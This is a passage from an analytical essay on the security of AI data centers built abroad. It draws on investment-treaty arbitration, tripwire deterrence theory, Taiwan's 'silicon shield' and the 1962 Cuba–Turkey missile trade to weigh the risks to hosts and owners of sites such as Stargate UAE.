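The host could also break its commitments. Iran had accepted the Vienna Convention before militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and its government then endorsed the occupation. The International Court of Justice ruled against Iran in May 1980. Iran freed the hostages in January 1981, after a deal in which the United States unfroze Iranian assets, but never returned the building.

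### Investment treaties and compensation

Investment treaties usually let the host take control of an asset and let the owner dispute the compensation afterwards. Wingtech gave formal notice under the treaty between China and the Netherlands in October 2025, which began a six-month period for talks before arbitration. In May 2026 it said it would seek about $8 billion from the Dutch state, IO+ (2026) reported.

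Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold?*, a legal analysis written soon after the order's suspension, finds the expropriation claim doubtful. Arbitrators would ask whether the minister's order had substantially deprived Wingtech of its investment, and he had not yet used it to block any decision. Wingtech might do better to argue that the Netherlands failed to treat it fairly and equitably by applying an emergency law in peacetime. The treaty has no exception for national security, but the Dutch could still plead necessity under general international law. Legal experts doubt that Wingtech will win the full amount it claims, according to Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference*.

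An American AI company would have fewer legal options in Abu Dhabi. The United States had no bilateral investment treaty with the UAE when the two governments announced the Stargate campus. The company could write arbitration into its contract or invest through a subsidiary in a country that has a treaty with the UAE. If G42 owns the machines, however, OpenAI would be a customer disputing a lease, and much of the financial loss would fall on the Emirati side.

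Arbitration also commonly takes several years, and winning does not guarantee payment. Former shareholders of the Russian oil company Yukos won $50 billion from Russia in 2014, and more than ten years later Russia had still not paid. An oil company that wins an award after five years can at least buy another oilfield with it, whereas an AI developer would be paid for chips that were by then obsolete. No award could make up for the months the developer spent without computers while its competitors had them.

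## Whether a small presence on allied soil deters attack

An investment treaty gives the owner of a data center abroad some protection against the host government, but none against a missile attack by another state. The owner's government can try to deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. Rivals readily believe this threat when the target is in the owner's home country, but they may doubt it when the target is abroad. The United States faced this problem throughout the Cold War, when it promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia. It kept troops in many of those countries, some in garrisons far too small to stop an invasion. Political scientists call such a force a tripwire, because an attack on it is supposed to bring in the rest of its country's armed forces. They disagree about whether tripwires deter attacks.

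### Schelling's argument about West Berlin

The American economist Thomas Schelling developed the theory in the 1950s and 1960s to solve a problem with US nuclear threats (Reiter 2025, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*). In 1954 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced that the United States might answer even minor aggression against an ally with nuclear war. But the Soviet Union could strike back, so its leaders could guess that a president would abandon the ally rather than commit national suicide. Schelling had studied bargaining, where a buyer gains by making it impossible to raise their own offer. He argued that a government could likewise make a threat believable by making it very hard to back down.

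West Berlin was Schelling's best-known example of a small force deterring an attack. The city lay deep inside East Germany, and the Western allies kept about 12,000 troops there, 7,000 of them American. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), quoted in *The Truth About Tripwires* (Reiter and Poast, 2021), Schelling asked what so few soldiers could do and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." He thought their deaths would put so much American pride and reputation at stake that the United States would have to keep fighting, so the garrison could apparently deter the whole Red Army.

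The argument depends on three conditions. The attacker must be unable to get what it wants without hitting the troops. The troops' deaths must then make their government fight when it might otherwise have stayed out. And the attacker must expect all of this, because if it miscalculates and starts a war, deterrence has failed even if the defender wins.

### Attacks that avoid the soldiers

The Soviet Union and East Germany could put pressure on Berlin without shooting at the garrison. The Soviets blockaded the land routes in 1948 and East Germany closed the border in 1961, and neither action set off the tripwire.

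Slack argues in *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018) that tripwires can deter a conventional invasion, but that a determined opponent will then turn to methods that fall short of one. American troops in Iraq and Syria have faced such attacks. The Quincy Institute reports in *U.S. Troops are Dangerously Vulnerable in the Middle East* (2024) that attacks there killed an American contractor and left many service members with brain injuries. Washington did not intend the posts in Iraq as tripwires, but the institute warns that they could become tripwires and pull the United States into a war it had not chosen.

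A garrison also protects only the territory that an attacker would have to cross. Alexander Lanoszka and Michael Hunzeker argued in 2018 for a permanent American base in Poland, but in 2025 they doubted that such a base would have stopped Russia from invading Ukraine.

Troops guarding an AI data center might deter a commando raid, but they would not stop the hacking and covert sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to try before missile strikes.

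### Whether soldiers' deaths lead to war

Schelling argued that a government would respond to the deaths of its troops to protect its reputation with other enemies and to satisfy the public's desire for revenge. Reiter and Poast doubt that either motive is strong enough to force a government to fight. The United States withdrew from Lebanon after the 1983 Beirut bombing that killed its peacekeepers, and from Somalia after its losses in Mogadishu in 1993, and neither withdrawal caused a public backlash. By the end of October 1941, German submarine attacks on two destroyers had killed 126 Americans, yet President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15 percent.

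Some surveys have found more anger. Michael Tomz asked people to imagine that a president had threatened to drive out an invader and then done nothing. Respondents disapproved of the president more when they read that 20 Americans had died in the early fighting. Graeme Davies and Robert Johns got a similar result in Britain with a story about captured soldiers and the deaths of four pilots. But both studies measured disapproval of a leader who had broken a promise, not support for going to war.

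Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested the tripwire idea more directly in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021). Their two experiments measured how hypothetical attacks on troops stationed overseas affected Americans' support for military escalation. The attacks increased support only modestly, and the pattern of answers fitted a desire for revenge better than concern for reputation. This counts against the theory because Schelling's threat was supposed to leave a president almost no choice but to respond.

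The experiments are not conclusive, since people who read about imaginary deaths may react less strongly than people who see coffins on television. *Coercion and Provocation*, another study based on survey experiments, proposes reputation and honour as the reason threats and force often seem to harden a country's resolve. Reiter and Poast cite research by Rachel Stein, which found that a vengeful public does not push a reluctant leader into war at the first provocation, but that a leader who wants a war can appeal to the public's anger. This evidence suggests that soldiers' deaths make it easier for a president to go to war but do not make it very hard to refuse.

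Reiter goes further in his 2025 book, arguing that governments avoid tying their own hands because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. He finds that Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not send small contingents to Europe to commit themselves to fight, and that every alliance treaty since 1945 has wording that lets its members stay out of a war. If he is right, a rival should expect the owner of a foreign data center to have also left itself free not to fight.

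### Korea, Belgium and the Soviet archives

Korea provides the best evidence of what an attacker thought about a small garrison. In March 1949 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there might be 20,000, compared with a South Korean army of about 60,000, and Stalin refused. By September, after most of the Americans had left, North Korea put the number at between 500 and 2,400. American officials described the remaining force as a tripwire.

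Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South in April 1950 and told Kim Il Sung that the war should be "quick and speedy", so that the Americans would have no time to react. Reiter and Poast conclude that large forces deter by making a quick victory unlikely, whereas a small tripwire force leaves the attacker free to attempt a fait accompli, in which it seizes its objective and leaves the defender to decide whether to fight to take it back.

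Much else changed between the two requests. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the Communists won the Chinese civil war that autumn. Reiter and Poast do not claim that the American withdrawal was enough to cause the war. They argue against the popular explanation that Secretary of State Dean Acheson's speech in January 1950 encouraged Stalin by seeming to leave South Korea outside the American defence perimeter. Soviet and Chinese officials privately dismissed the speech as a smokescreen.

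The United States entered the Korean War within days, so Stalin was wrong to think it would not have time to act. A defender that is willing to fight can still fail to deter an attacker that expects to win before the defender can respond.

Reiter and Poast's other main case is Belgium in 1914. Germany's war plan required its army to cross Belgium very quickly, and Alfred von Schlieffen, who devised the plan, wrote in 1912 that this would be very difficult if the British army was there. Reiter and Poast think a large British force in Belgium could have prevented the First World War. The case supports their argument for large deployments, but it is weak evidence against small ones because Britain had no troops in Belgium.

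Reiter and Poast also use Soviet and East German archives to challenge Schelling's claim that the garrison in West Berlin deterred an attack. The records contain no plan to invade the western half of the city, even as a contingency. Soviet leaders were more concerned with sustaining East Germany's economy and keeping its people from leaving. Reiter and Poast conclude that the garrison did not deter an attack, because nobody intended one.

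The Danish naval officer Anders Puck Nielsen doubts this in *Do tripwire forces work?* (2021). He argues that nobody can observe successful deterrence, since the enemy might not have attacked anyway, and that American nuclear weapons surely backed the soldiers in Berlin. Soviet officials had no reason to discuss an invasion if it was obviously suicidal. The archives do show that they worried in 1961 about how the West would react to a closed border. This suggests that they took Western power seriously, but it can't show how much the 12,000 soldiers added to that power.

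Slack argues that a tripwire force deters attack if the state that deployed it can send more forces after it is attacked. He assumes that nationalism will make that state want to do so. He compares several cases, including Cyprus in 1974, where the British presence did not deter Turkey because Britain could not escalate. Another is Chad, where France sent and withdrew troops several times between 1978 and 1987, and Libya's side won after one of the withdrawals.

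Korea fits Slack's theory almost as well as it fits Reiter and Poast's. In early 1950 the United States had few forces ready to send, and Stalin knew it. The two theories differ mainly on where the stronger forces need to be. Slack thinks they can be based elsewhere if they can arrive in time to deny the attacker the territory.

That reasoning does not apply well to data centers. An army that arrives two weeks late can still drive an invader out of a city, but it can't restore a destroyed data center. Reinforcements might protect the owner's other sites, but for the destroyed one the owner could only threaten to punish the attacker.

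### Evidence from larger samples

Historical cases can show what leaders were thinking, but researchers may choose them badly. In *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs*, Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014) instead identified 23 publicly known deployments of nuclear weapons to foreign countries between 1945 and 2000, including the American weapons in Turkey, and asked whether other states attacked the hosts less often. An alliance with a nuclear power considerably reduced the risk of attack, but stationing the weapons on the ally's soil made no measurable difference.

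Nuclear weapons stationed on allied soil may be the closest comparison to an AI cluster, because they are valuable equipment rather than infantry. But nuclear powers may send weapons to the allies they consider most at risk, which would hide some of the weapons' benefit. Attacks on nuclear-armed states' allies are also rare, so the study could easily miss a small effect. Even so, it gives a host little reason to think that expensive American property can replace an American promise to defend it. The United States had no mutual defence treaty with the UAE when the two governments announced the Stargate campus in May 2025.

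Research on conventional forces is more favourable to a presence abroad. *Being There*, a draft paper by Gartzke and Kagotani (2017), examined American deployments since the Second World War. It found that allies were safer when they hosted a larger share of American military strength, and less safe when American forces were nearby but not on their soil. Gartzke and Kagotani think this is because forces offshore can go anywhere, which leaves rivals uncertain, while a base shows which allies matter most to Washington.

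In their account, soldiers deter attack by showing which allies a government prioritizes, even if their deaths would not compel it to respond. The signal depends on each ally's share of the troops, which a government can't raise for every ally at once. A data center might send a similar signal if it held a large share of its owner's computing power. A state that followed the usual advice to spread its machines across many countries would weaken that signal at each site.

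### What the host needs to hear

The host also has to believe that its ally will protect it. Otherwise it may respond to a threat by closing the site. Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg argue in *Trivial Tripwires?* (2023) that allies care about military capability as well as resolve, so troops who can fight reassure them more than a token force does. Reiter and Poast reach a similar conclusion about enemies.

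Reassuring an ally may be harder than deterring an attacker. Denis Healey, a British defence secretary in the 1960s, joked that deterring the Russians took only 5 percent credibility, while reassuring the Europeans took 95 percent. The logic is sound, because an attacker that would lose everything in a nuclear war has to take even a small chance of one seriously, while an ally that would be destroyed if the promise to defend it failed wants to be nearly certain that the promise will be kept.

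*How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire* describes how a very credible promise can also lead an ally to pull away from its protector, limit what the protector can do or build up its own forces. A host that feared its guest would start a war might prefer a less committed guest. If the guest ran an AI cluster, the host could forbid military work or frontier training on its soil.

### An invented strike calculation

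A simple calculation shows how these effects combine. Suppose that a rival is deciding whether to bomb an AI cluster. A strike pays if

qG > rL + hM

Here q is the chance that the strike succeeds and G is what the rival gains if it does. The owner retaliates with probability r and inflicts a loss of L. The host retaliates with probability h and inflicts a loss of M. All the numbers below are invented.

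| Situation | Expected gain, qG | Expected loss, rL + hM | Does a strike pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home: q = 0.3, r = 0.5, no host | 30 | 40 | No |
| Abroad: q = 0.3, r = 0.2, h = 0.5 | 30 | 16 + 10 = 26 | Yes |
| Abroad, owner likelier to respond: r = 0.4 | 30 | 32 + 10 = 42 | No |
| Same, but the site is easier to hit: q = 0.45 | 45 | 42 | Yes |

In every row G is 100, L is 80 and M is 20. The host adds 10 to the rival's expected loss, so relocation increases that loss only if r, the owner's chance of retaliating, falls by less than 0.125. If r drops from 0.5 to 0.2, the host's contribution offsets less than half of the resulting reduction in the rival's expected loss. The rival no longer expects to gain from a strike once r rises above 0.25.

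A tripwire is meant to raise r. Even a modest effect, like the one Musgrave and Ward found, could matter when the rival is close to indifferent about striking. If the presence of soldiers raised r from 0.2 to 0.3, the rival's expected loss would rise from 26 to 34, and the strike would no longer be worthwhile. The same increase would not prevent the strike if r started at 0.05. Air defences, which are closer to what Reiter and Poast recommend, instead lower q, the strike's chance of success. With r at 0.2, lowering q from 0.3 to 0.25 would be just enough to prevent the strike.

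The rival acts on its own estimate of each number. If the probability that the owner would retaliate is 0.4 but the rival believes it is 0.2, the rival attacks and may well get the war it had ruled out, much as Stalin did in Korea. Moving a project abroad makes this mistake more likely, because the rival has to guess the intentions of two governments. The formula also leaves out hacking the site, which may have far milder consequences for the rival than bombing it.

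### Machines instead of soldiers

A government that loses a data center loses money and time, but perhaps no lives, which probably makes it less likely to retaliate. A large AI site can run with few people in the building at night, and a missile aimed at its substation might kill nobody. In a survey of how Americans respond to cyberattacks, Kreps and Das (2017) found that support for retaliation depended heavily on whether Americans had died.

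Some experts expect governments to respond to attacks on companies. In *Corporations in the Crosshairs* (2026), Lin-Greenberg, Harris and Cebul report on a simulated crisis over Ukraine, set in 2030. The 29 players included retired generals and admirals, former officials and business executives, divided into teams for the United States, Europe, Russia and the companies. Cyberattacks and physical attacks on commercial property led to escalation, contrary to the view that such targets are less provocative than military ones. A single game can show that such escalation is possible, but not how often it would happen. The players were also already in a confrontation between nuclear powers, where any attack would look like part of the wider conflict.

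The March 2026 attacks on Amazon's sites are a poor test for a similar reason, since the war had begun before the drones arrived.

Ownership also complicates the response, because a data center does not belong as clearly to one country as a soldier does. At Stargate UAE, an Emirati company probably owns the chips and an American company uses them, so a rival could claim that it had attacked the UAE, not the United States. An American president who wanted to avoid a war could say the same. If the president wanted to retaliate, the American technicians on the site would provide a better reason than the machines.

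Owners could station troops beside the machines to make them more like a garrison. This would raise the stakes of a missile attack, but it would also make the site look more like a military target. Iran justified its strikes by saying that the data centers supported enemy military and intelligence activities, according to Lawfare, and the presence of troops would have made that claim easier to believe.

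### Taiwan's silicon shield

Economic value might lead a protector to intervene even if no soldiers die. People make this argument about Taiwan, whose factories produce most of the world's most advanced chips. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" in a 2001 book. In the usual version of the theory, the United States would defend the island to keep the chips flowing, and China will not attack because it needs them too.

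There is little historical support for the American half of the theory. The US Navy moved into the Taiwan Strait in 1950 and Washington signed a defence treaty with Taiwan in 1954, decades before the island's leading chip maker, TSMC, was founded in 1987. The United States therefore had other reasons to protect Taiwan, and it ended the treaty in 1980, when the chip industry was still small. Chips may have strengthened its interest since then. China also refrained from invading before Taiwan had a chip industry. In 2021, Reiter and Poast offered a simpler explanation for the peace, that Taiwan's own forces could repel a landing, but China has kept building ships since then.

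Other cases show that economic value sometimes brings in a protector. In 1990 Iraq invaded Kuwait, which had no American garrison or defence treaty, and the United States led a war to free it. Kuwait's oil was an important reason, along with the danger to Saudi Arabia. But after the 2019 attack on Saudi oil facilities, which Washington blamed on Iran, the United States sent troops and air defences and did not bomb Iran. One difference was that Kuwait's oilfields could still be recovered, while the Saudi facilities had already been damaged and repairs soon restored production.

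After an invasion, Taiwan's chip factories would be more like a destroyed data center than like Kuwait's oilfields. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the factories unable to operate, because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers. The United States therefore has a strong economic reason to prevent a war over Taiwan, but fighting one would not save the chip supply. Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in 2021 that Taiwan should threaten to destroy the factories if China invaded. Their plan relies on China's need for the chips to deter an invasion, rather than on the factories' value to attract a rescuer.

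The protector can also reduce its dependence on what it protects. The United States has subsidised TSMC's factories in Arizona, and critics in Taiwan fear that this will weaken the protection the island gets from American reliance on its chips. An AI cluster abroad would start with less of this protection, since its owner could replace it with machines at home within a few years. Losing the cluster would hurt the owner most during a close race, when a delay of several months could decide who led.

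China's side of the theory fits an AI cluster even less well. China buys Taiwanese chips, so it would lose something if the factories were destroyed, although American export controls have already reduced that loss by keeping the best AI chips from Chinese buyers. But a rival that feared an American AI project would benefit if the project's data center were destroyed, and the benefit would grow with the project's value.

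Some Americans would rather station soldiers on Taiwan to deter an attack than rely on its factories to do so. A small group of US marines went there in 2018, officially to protect diplomatic staff. In *Death Without Deterrence, or Why Tripwire Forces Are Not Enough* (2021), Poast and Reiter discuss calls for a larger tripwire force and point to a Chinese admiral who thought Americans feared casualties above all. If China's leaders share his view, they might see a few hundred exposed Americans as a reason for the United States to stay out.

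## The missiles in Turkey and Cuba, 1962

Nuclear missiles close to a rival's border endanger the rival in a way that a few hundred marines on Taiwan would not endanger Beijing. By October 1962, the United States had put 15 Jupiter missiles in Turkey and 30 in Italy, and the Soviet Union had missiles in Cuba, 90 miles from Florida, where it was secretly building launch sites. Within two weeks of learning about the Cuban sites, President Kennedy came close to bombing them, then secretly agreed to remove the missiles from Turkey in exchange for the withdrawal of the Soviet ones, and neither superpower asked its host first.

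### Why Italy and Turkey accepted the Jupiters

In 1957 the Eisenhower administration decided to offer missiles to its European allies, largely to strengthen their confidence in American protection. It promised Britain 60 Thor missiles, partly to repair relations after Suez. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik that October, the administration persuaded NATO to approve missiles for the continent as well. Bernstein (1980) notes in *The Cuban Missile Crisis* that most members then refused to take any because they feared antagonising Moscow or stirring up opposition at home, and that only Italy and Turkey agreed.

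The Turkish government wanted a visible sign of its importance to the alliance, and its generals thought the missiles were useful. Italian officials believed that hosting missiles had given Italy a "particular status", according to a document described by the National Security Archive (2023), a Washington research institute that collects declassified records.

Under an agreement of October 1959, Turkey owned the missiles, while the United States owned the nuclear warheads and kept them in its own troops' custody. Soldiers from both countries manned the sites. On paper, NATO's commander in Europe, an American, could order a launch only if both governments approved. But nobody could be sure what would happen if Turkish troops seized the weapons during a clash with the Soviet Union and tried to fire them.

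The Jupiters were poor weapons for retaliation because they were unlikely to survive a Soviet attack. They took hours to prepare for firing, and their skins were so thin that a sniper's bullet could disable one. They were therefore militarily useful only if NATO fired first. Members of Congress warned in a secret report that the Soviet Union would logically try to destroy them at the start of a war. In February 1961 the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy urged Kennedy's new administration not to start building the Turkish sites and to send a Polaris submarine instead. The submarine would carry 16 missiles and be very hard for the Soviets to find.

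Kennedy ordered a review and then went ahead with the missiles. He felt that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had bullied him at their Vienna summit in June 1961, and a State Department official advised that cancelling the missiles "might seem a weakness". The Turks also objected strongly to cancelling them. The missiles became operational in March 1962, although Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought them provocative. On August 23 Kennedy asked the Defense Department what it could do to remove them from Turkey, but Bernstein found no sign that it did anything over the next seven weeks.

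### What Khrushchev wanted in Cuba

The Soviet leadership gave final approval to its own deployment in Cuba on June 10, 1962. By late October, almost 43,000 Soviet troops were on the island, with 36 nuclear warheads for R-12 missiles, which could not have reached the United States from Soviet soil. Another 24 warheads, for the longer-range R-14, arrived on October 25 but never left their ship. The force also had 98 warheads for cruise missiles, short-range rockets and bombers, which it could have used against an invasion. These figures come from Soviet military records published by the National Security Archive (2013).

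Historians disagree about what the missiles were for. Anastas Mikoyan, the Soviet deputy prime minister, told Fidel Castro in November 1962 that their only purpose was to deter an American attack on Cuba. Castro's forces had defeated an American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, and Moscow expected another attempt. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation between Castro and Mikoyan* (1962) gives his explanation at length. But Mikoyan was trying to calm an angry Castro, so he had good reason to say that the missiles had been sent for Cuba's sake.

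The troops and short-range weapons fit Mikoyan's account. The R-12s could also have deterred an invasion by threatening American cities. But by Bernstein's figures, the medium-range missiles in Cuba made up a third of the Soviet strategic arsenal, so Khrushchev may well have wanted to narrow the American lead quickly. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, feared that Khrushchev meant to trade Cuba for Berlin, while the American diplomat Averell Harriman thought Khrushchev was under pressure to respond to the ring of American bases around the Soviet Union. Radchenko and Zubok had access to newly released Russian documents, and their *Blundering on the brink* emphasises Khrushchev's resentment of American assertiveness in Europe and his fear that an invasion of Cuba would humiliate Moscow. He probably had several of these motives.

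The plan depended on secrecy. Mikoyan told the Cubans that the Soviet military had asked for four months to carry it out, and that missiles the Americans did not know about would have been a powerful deterrent. The second claim makes sense only if Khrushchev intended to reveal the missiles once they were ready. Sergei Biryuzov, the commander of Soviet missile forces, had visited Cuba disguised as an agricultural expert and reported that palm trees would hide the missiles. In July General Igor Statsenko, who commanded the missile division, flew over the sites and saw that the trees stood 40 to 50 feet apart and covered a sixteenth of the ground. His team told their superiors, but the news apparently never reached Khrushchev.

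### The case for striking before the missiles were ready

An American U-2 spy plane photographed the sites on October 14, and Kennedy learned of them two days later. Statsenko afterward reported that all 24 R-12 launchers were ready to fire on October 27, which gave Washington 11 days to respond. The Americans didn't know this date. Bernstein, using CIA reports, says the launchers were ready a few days earlier.

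In a memorandum of October 17, reproduced in State Department records, CIA director John McCone proposed giving Khrushchev and Castro a chance to act at once and, if they did not, making a "massive surprise strike" on the missile sites, air defences and airfields. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also favoured an air attack. On October 21 the chief of the air force put the chances of hitting the known targets at 90 percent, according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*.

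It isn't clear exactly what he meant by that figure. If each of the 24 launchers had a 90 percent chance of being destroyed, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all was 0.9²⁴, or about 8 percent. On average, two or three would have survived. Even at 97 percent for each launcher, the chance that at least one survived would still have been about half.

The Americans were in a hurry because a launcher that survived the bombing could not fire back until the missiles were ready. After that, a single surviving launcher might destroy a city. A strike in the last week of October would gain the Americans about as much as one in the third week, but at far greater risk. Any state that sees a rival building such a weapon has the same incentive to strike before the rival finishes, and the incentive grows as the completion date approaches.

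The missiles' location also made a strike easier to consider. Kennedy's advisers weren't proposing to bomb the missiles in the Soviet Union that could already reach the United States. They could consider bombing Cuba because it was a small neighbour with no nuclear weapons of its own, and because Khrushchev might choose not to go to war over it.

McNamara argued for a naval blockade instead. According to JFK: The Last Speech's *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026), he said it would cause the least trouble with allies, avoid a surprise attack contrary to American tradition, and be less likely to provoke a Soviet response that led to general war. Kennedy pointed out its main weakness, that more missiles would become operational during the blockade. He chose it anyway and announced it on October 22 as a "quarantine".

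The United States could blockade Cuba because Soviet supplies had to cross an ocean that the US Navy controlled. Ships carrying parts of the missile division turned back on October 25, so the R-14 sites never received their missiles. Mikoyan told the Cubans that Moscow had expected a blockade and had no way to break one. It couldn't use its navy or air force so far from home, and it couldn't blockade the American bases in Turkey in return. It could apply similar pressure only in Berlin.

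The blockade did not affect the R-12 missiles already in Cuba, where Soviet crews kept working. Kennedy told his advisers on October 26 that he would get the missiles out "only by invading or trading".

### The danger to Turkey

The advisers feared that the Soviet Union would answer an attack on Cuba with an attack on Turkey. By Bernstein's estimate, the bombing and invasion might have killed 15,000 to 20,000 Soviet personnel, and Khrushchev could hardly have ignored that. The Jupiters were an obvious target for retaliation. Turkey had no part in the quarrel over Cuba, but it might have been attacked because of an American decision, and Washington had no plan to ask its permission.

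Kennedy also worried that someone in Turkey might start a nuclear war. After he raised the matter with Paul Nitze, an assistant defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs ordered NATO's commander to make sure that nobody fired a Jupiter without the president's specific authorisation, even if the Soviet Union attacked the sites with nuclear weapons. If anyone tried to fire the missiles, the American custodians were to "destroy or make inoperable the weapons", according to the order as quoted by the History News Network. Turkey had agreed to host the missiles as protection against a Soviet attack, but under these orders American soldiers in Turkey might have had to destroy them during one.

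Moscow had a similar fear about its own officers. Soviet commanders in Cuba needed codes from Moscow to fire the R-12s, but they could physically launch the short-range nuclear weapons themselves. Some later said they had received oral permission to use those weapons against an American landing if they lost contact with Moscow. On October 27 the Soviet defence minister sent them a strict order not to do so.

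On the same day, some of Kennedy's advisers proposed disabling the Jupiters, telling the Soviet Union, and then attacking Cuba. They hoped Moscow would have less reason to hit Turkey. Vice President Lyndon Johnson asked why they did not accept a trade if they were prepared to give up the Jupiters anyway.

Other allies were exposed to the same risk. Canada's prime minister, John Diefenbaker, refused to let American nuclear bombers use Canadian airfields during the crisis. Macmillan offered to take the Thor missiles in England out of service temporarily if that would help Khrushchev save face. Britain could make this offer more easily than Turkey could, because it had its own nuclear weapons and the Thors were an addition to them.

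### How Kennedy traded the Jupiters away

Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, suggested a trade on October 17, and two days later McNamara said the United States would have to give up at least its missile bases in Italy and Turkey. Kennedy accepted on October 20 that he might have to offer the Jupiters eventually, but refused to begin with a concession.

The State Department then asked Raymond Hare, the ambassador in Ankara, how Turkey would react. Hare replied that Turkish officials would be very angry if Washington sacrificed their interests to placate Moscow. They prided themselves on their independence and regarded Cuba as a Soviet "stooge". He reluctantly suggested a secret agreement with Moscow, without Turkey's knowledge, followed by the prompt removal of the missiles.

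On October 26 Khrushchev offered to withdraw his missiles in return for an end to the blockade and a promise not to invade Cuba. The next morning he publicly demanded that the United States remove its Jupiters too. Kennedy regretted that the public demand had ended any chance of talking privately to the Turks, who had already rejected the idea. But he also asked how he could justify risking nuclear war over missiles of so little military value.

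That evening his brother Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiters would leave Turkey within four or five months. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal of the Soviet missiles from Cuba on October 28. Only nine American officials knew of the arrangement, according to Portside's *The Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2023). The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* recounts that President Kennedy told former president Harry Truman he had rejected the trade. Kennedy's speechwriter Theodore Sorensen altered Robert Kennedy's memoir to hide the trade, and admitted this only in 1989. Writing before that admission, Bernstein could establish only that Robert Kennedy had made a "hedged promise".

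Kennedy wanted secrecy mainly because he feared that other allies would stop trusting American promises. This fear was probably exaggerated. Bernstein finds that the West German and Dutch governments would have disliked a public trade, but that Norwegian and Greek officials were willing to accept one. Belgium's ambassador to NATO proposed the same exchange two days before Khrushchev did.

### How the hosts fared

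The Kennedy administration told Turkey that it wanted to modernise NATO's forces by replacing the Jupiters with Polaris submarines. This explanation was true but incomplete. Nash (1997), in *The other missiles of October*, cites Joint Chiefs estimates that a Polaris missile was twice as likely as a Jupiter to survive an attack without warning, and 20 times as likely to survive one with warning. But a submarine at sea gave Turkey less prestige and no veto.

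Turkey's foreign minister agreed to the missiles' removal in January 1963, while the generals held out for better terms. They wanted Turkish crews on the submarines, but Washington refused. It had planned to cut military aid to $120 million but now let its negotiator discuss equipment worth up to $150 million. It also promised earlier delivery of fighter-bombers, a role in choosing the submarines' targets and a visit by one of the submarines. The USS *Sam Houston* reached the port of Izmir on April 14, and the last Jupiter in Turkey came down ten days later.

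Turkey therefore had some bargaining power, since Washington wanted its signature, but it didn't know that Kennedy had promised Khrushchev a deadline for removing the missiles. Had the Turkish generals known this, they could probably have asked for much more than an extra $30 million in equipment. The Italians came closer to guessing, and some told Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, that the April 1 date for starting the removals was a sign of a deal with Moscow.

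Nash finds that removing the missiles did no serious damage to relations with Turkey, and notes that it also rid both hosts of weapons that would have attracted an attack. Even so, he concludes that the United States kept the deal secret from allies that relied on it for security and "bartered away part of that security" for its own. In 1970 İsmet İnönü, who had been Turkey's prime minister during the crisis, told parliament that his government had learned of the deal.

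Castro was angrier because Moscow had neither consulted him on the withdrawal nor told him that it would accept inspections in Cuba. At the November 4 meeting he compared this to the Platt Amendment, through which the United States had once controlled Cuba's foreign policy. He told Mikoyan that "by no means were we thinking" that the missiles would leave.

But Castro controlled the ground, so he could block the inspections. U Thant, the head of the United Nations, failed to change his mind, according to State Department minutes of October 31. The Americans settled for looking at the departing ships from outside. Mikoyan later joked to Castro that the Americans had seen only "boxes kind of like coffins", according to a conversation published by the National Security Archive.

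Castro also tried to keep the short-range nuclear weapons, which Washington didn't know about. Mikoyan at first planned to hand them over once Cuban soldiers had learned to use them. He changed his mind after Castro ordered his forces to fire at low-flying American planes and told Cuba's representative at the United Nations that the country had tactical nuclear weapons. Moscow couldn't control its ally, so giving it these weapons was too dangerous. Mikoyan told Castro that an unpublished Soviet law forbade the transfer, and the last warheads left on December 1.

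By then Khrushchev had also agreed to withdraw Soviet bombers from Cuba. Castro said that this left Cuba worse off than before the crisis, and that American guarantees meant little. He had reason to doubt them, since a State Department official had already noted that Washington could set aside its promise if Cuba behaved badly enough. Mikoyan thought Cuba was safer than it had been in June. He was probably right, because the United States did not invade in the decades that followed, though Cuba had no say in the Soviet-American bargain that made it safer.

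### Where a data center differs from a missile

The missiles of 1962 mattered largely because of where they stood. The Soviet Union could hit Washington with an R-12 only from somewhere like Cuba, and the missile would have arrived within minutes. A data center differs mainly in that its location does not shorten a rival's warning of an attack. A developer that moved a cluster from Abu Dhabi to Texas could train the same model there, and if that model could plan devastating cyberattacks, its owner could launch them from either place. A rival therefore has less reason to fear the location of an AI site than Kennedy had to fear missiles in Cuba, and it gains less from a deal that only sends the machines home.

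An AI developer also gains no military advantage from being close to a rival. The superpowers accepted exposed sites because their missiles had to be within range of their targets. A cluster within easy reach of a rival's drones runs a similar risk in exchange for electricity or capital, which the developer might find somewhere safer.

A country could probably hide what an AI site is doing, but not the site itself. A gigawatt campus is much harder to hide than a missile. But the Americans who photographed the launchers in Cuba never found a nuclear warhead there, and on October 22 they underestimated the number of Soviet troops, putting it at no more than 10,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Scholars Shed New Light on Cuban Missile Crisis*. A satellite can similarly show that an AI site is drawing power, but not whether its chips are training a frontier model or serving customers.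 Kennedy's advisers correctly assumed that the warheads were in Cuba, and a frightened rival might likewise assume the worst about a cluster.

A rival would also face a different deadline. Bombing a missile site becomes much more dangerous once the missiles can fire, whereas a finished data center can't fire back. Instead, the timing of an attack affects how much it would achieve. During construction, it would destroy mostly concrete and electrical equipment, though a threat at that stage, such as Iran's against the unfinished Stargate UAE, might still scare off investors. Once the chips arrive, an attack would destroy most of the site's value. To stop a particular model, the rival would have to act before training ends and the developer copies the weights elsewhere. Each new training run would create another deadline, and the rival could not photograph a run's progress as a U-2 photographed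 the launchers.

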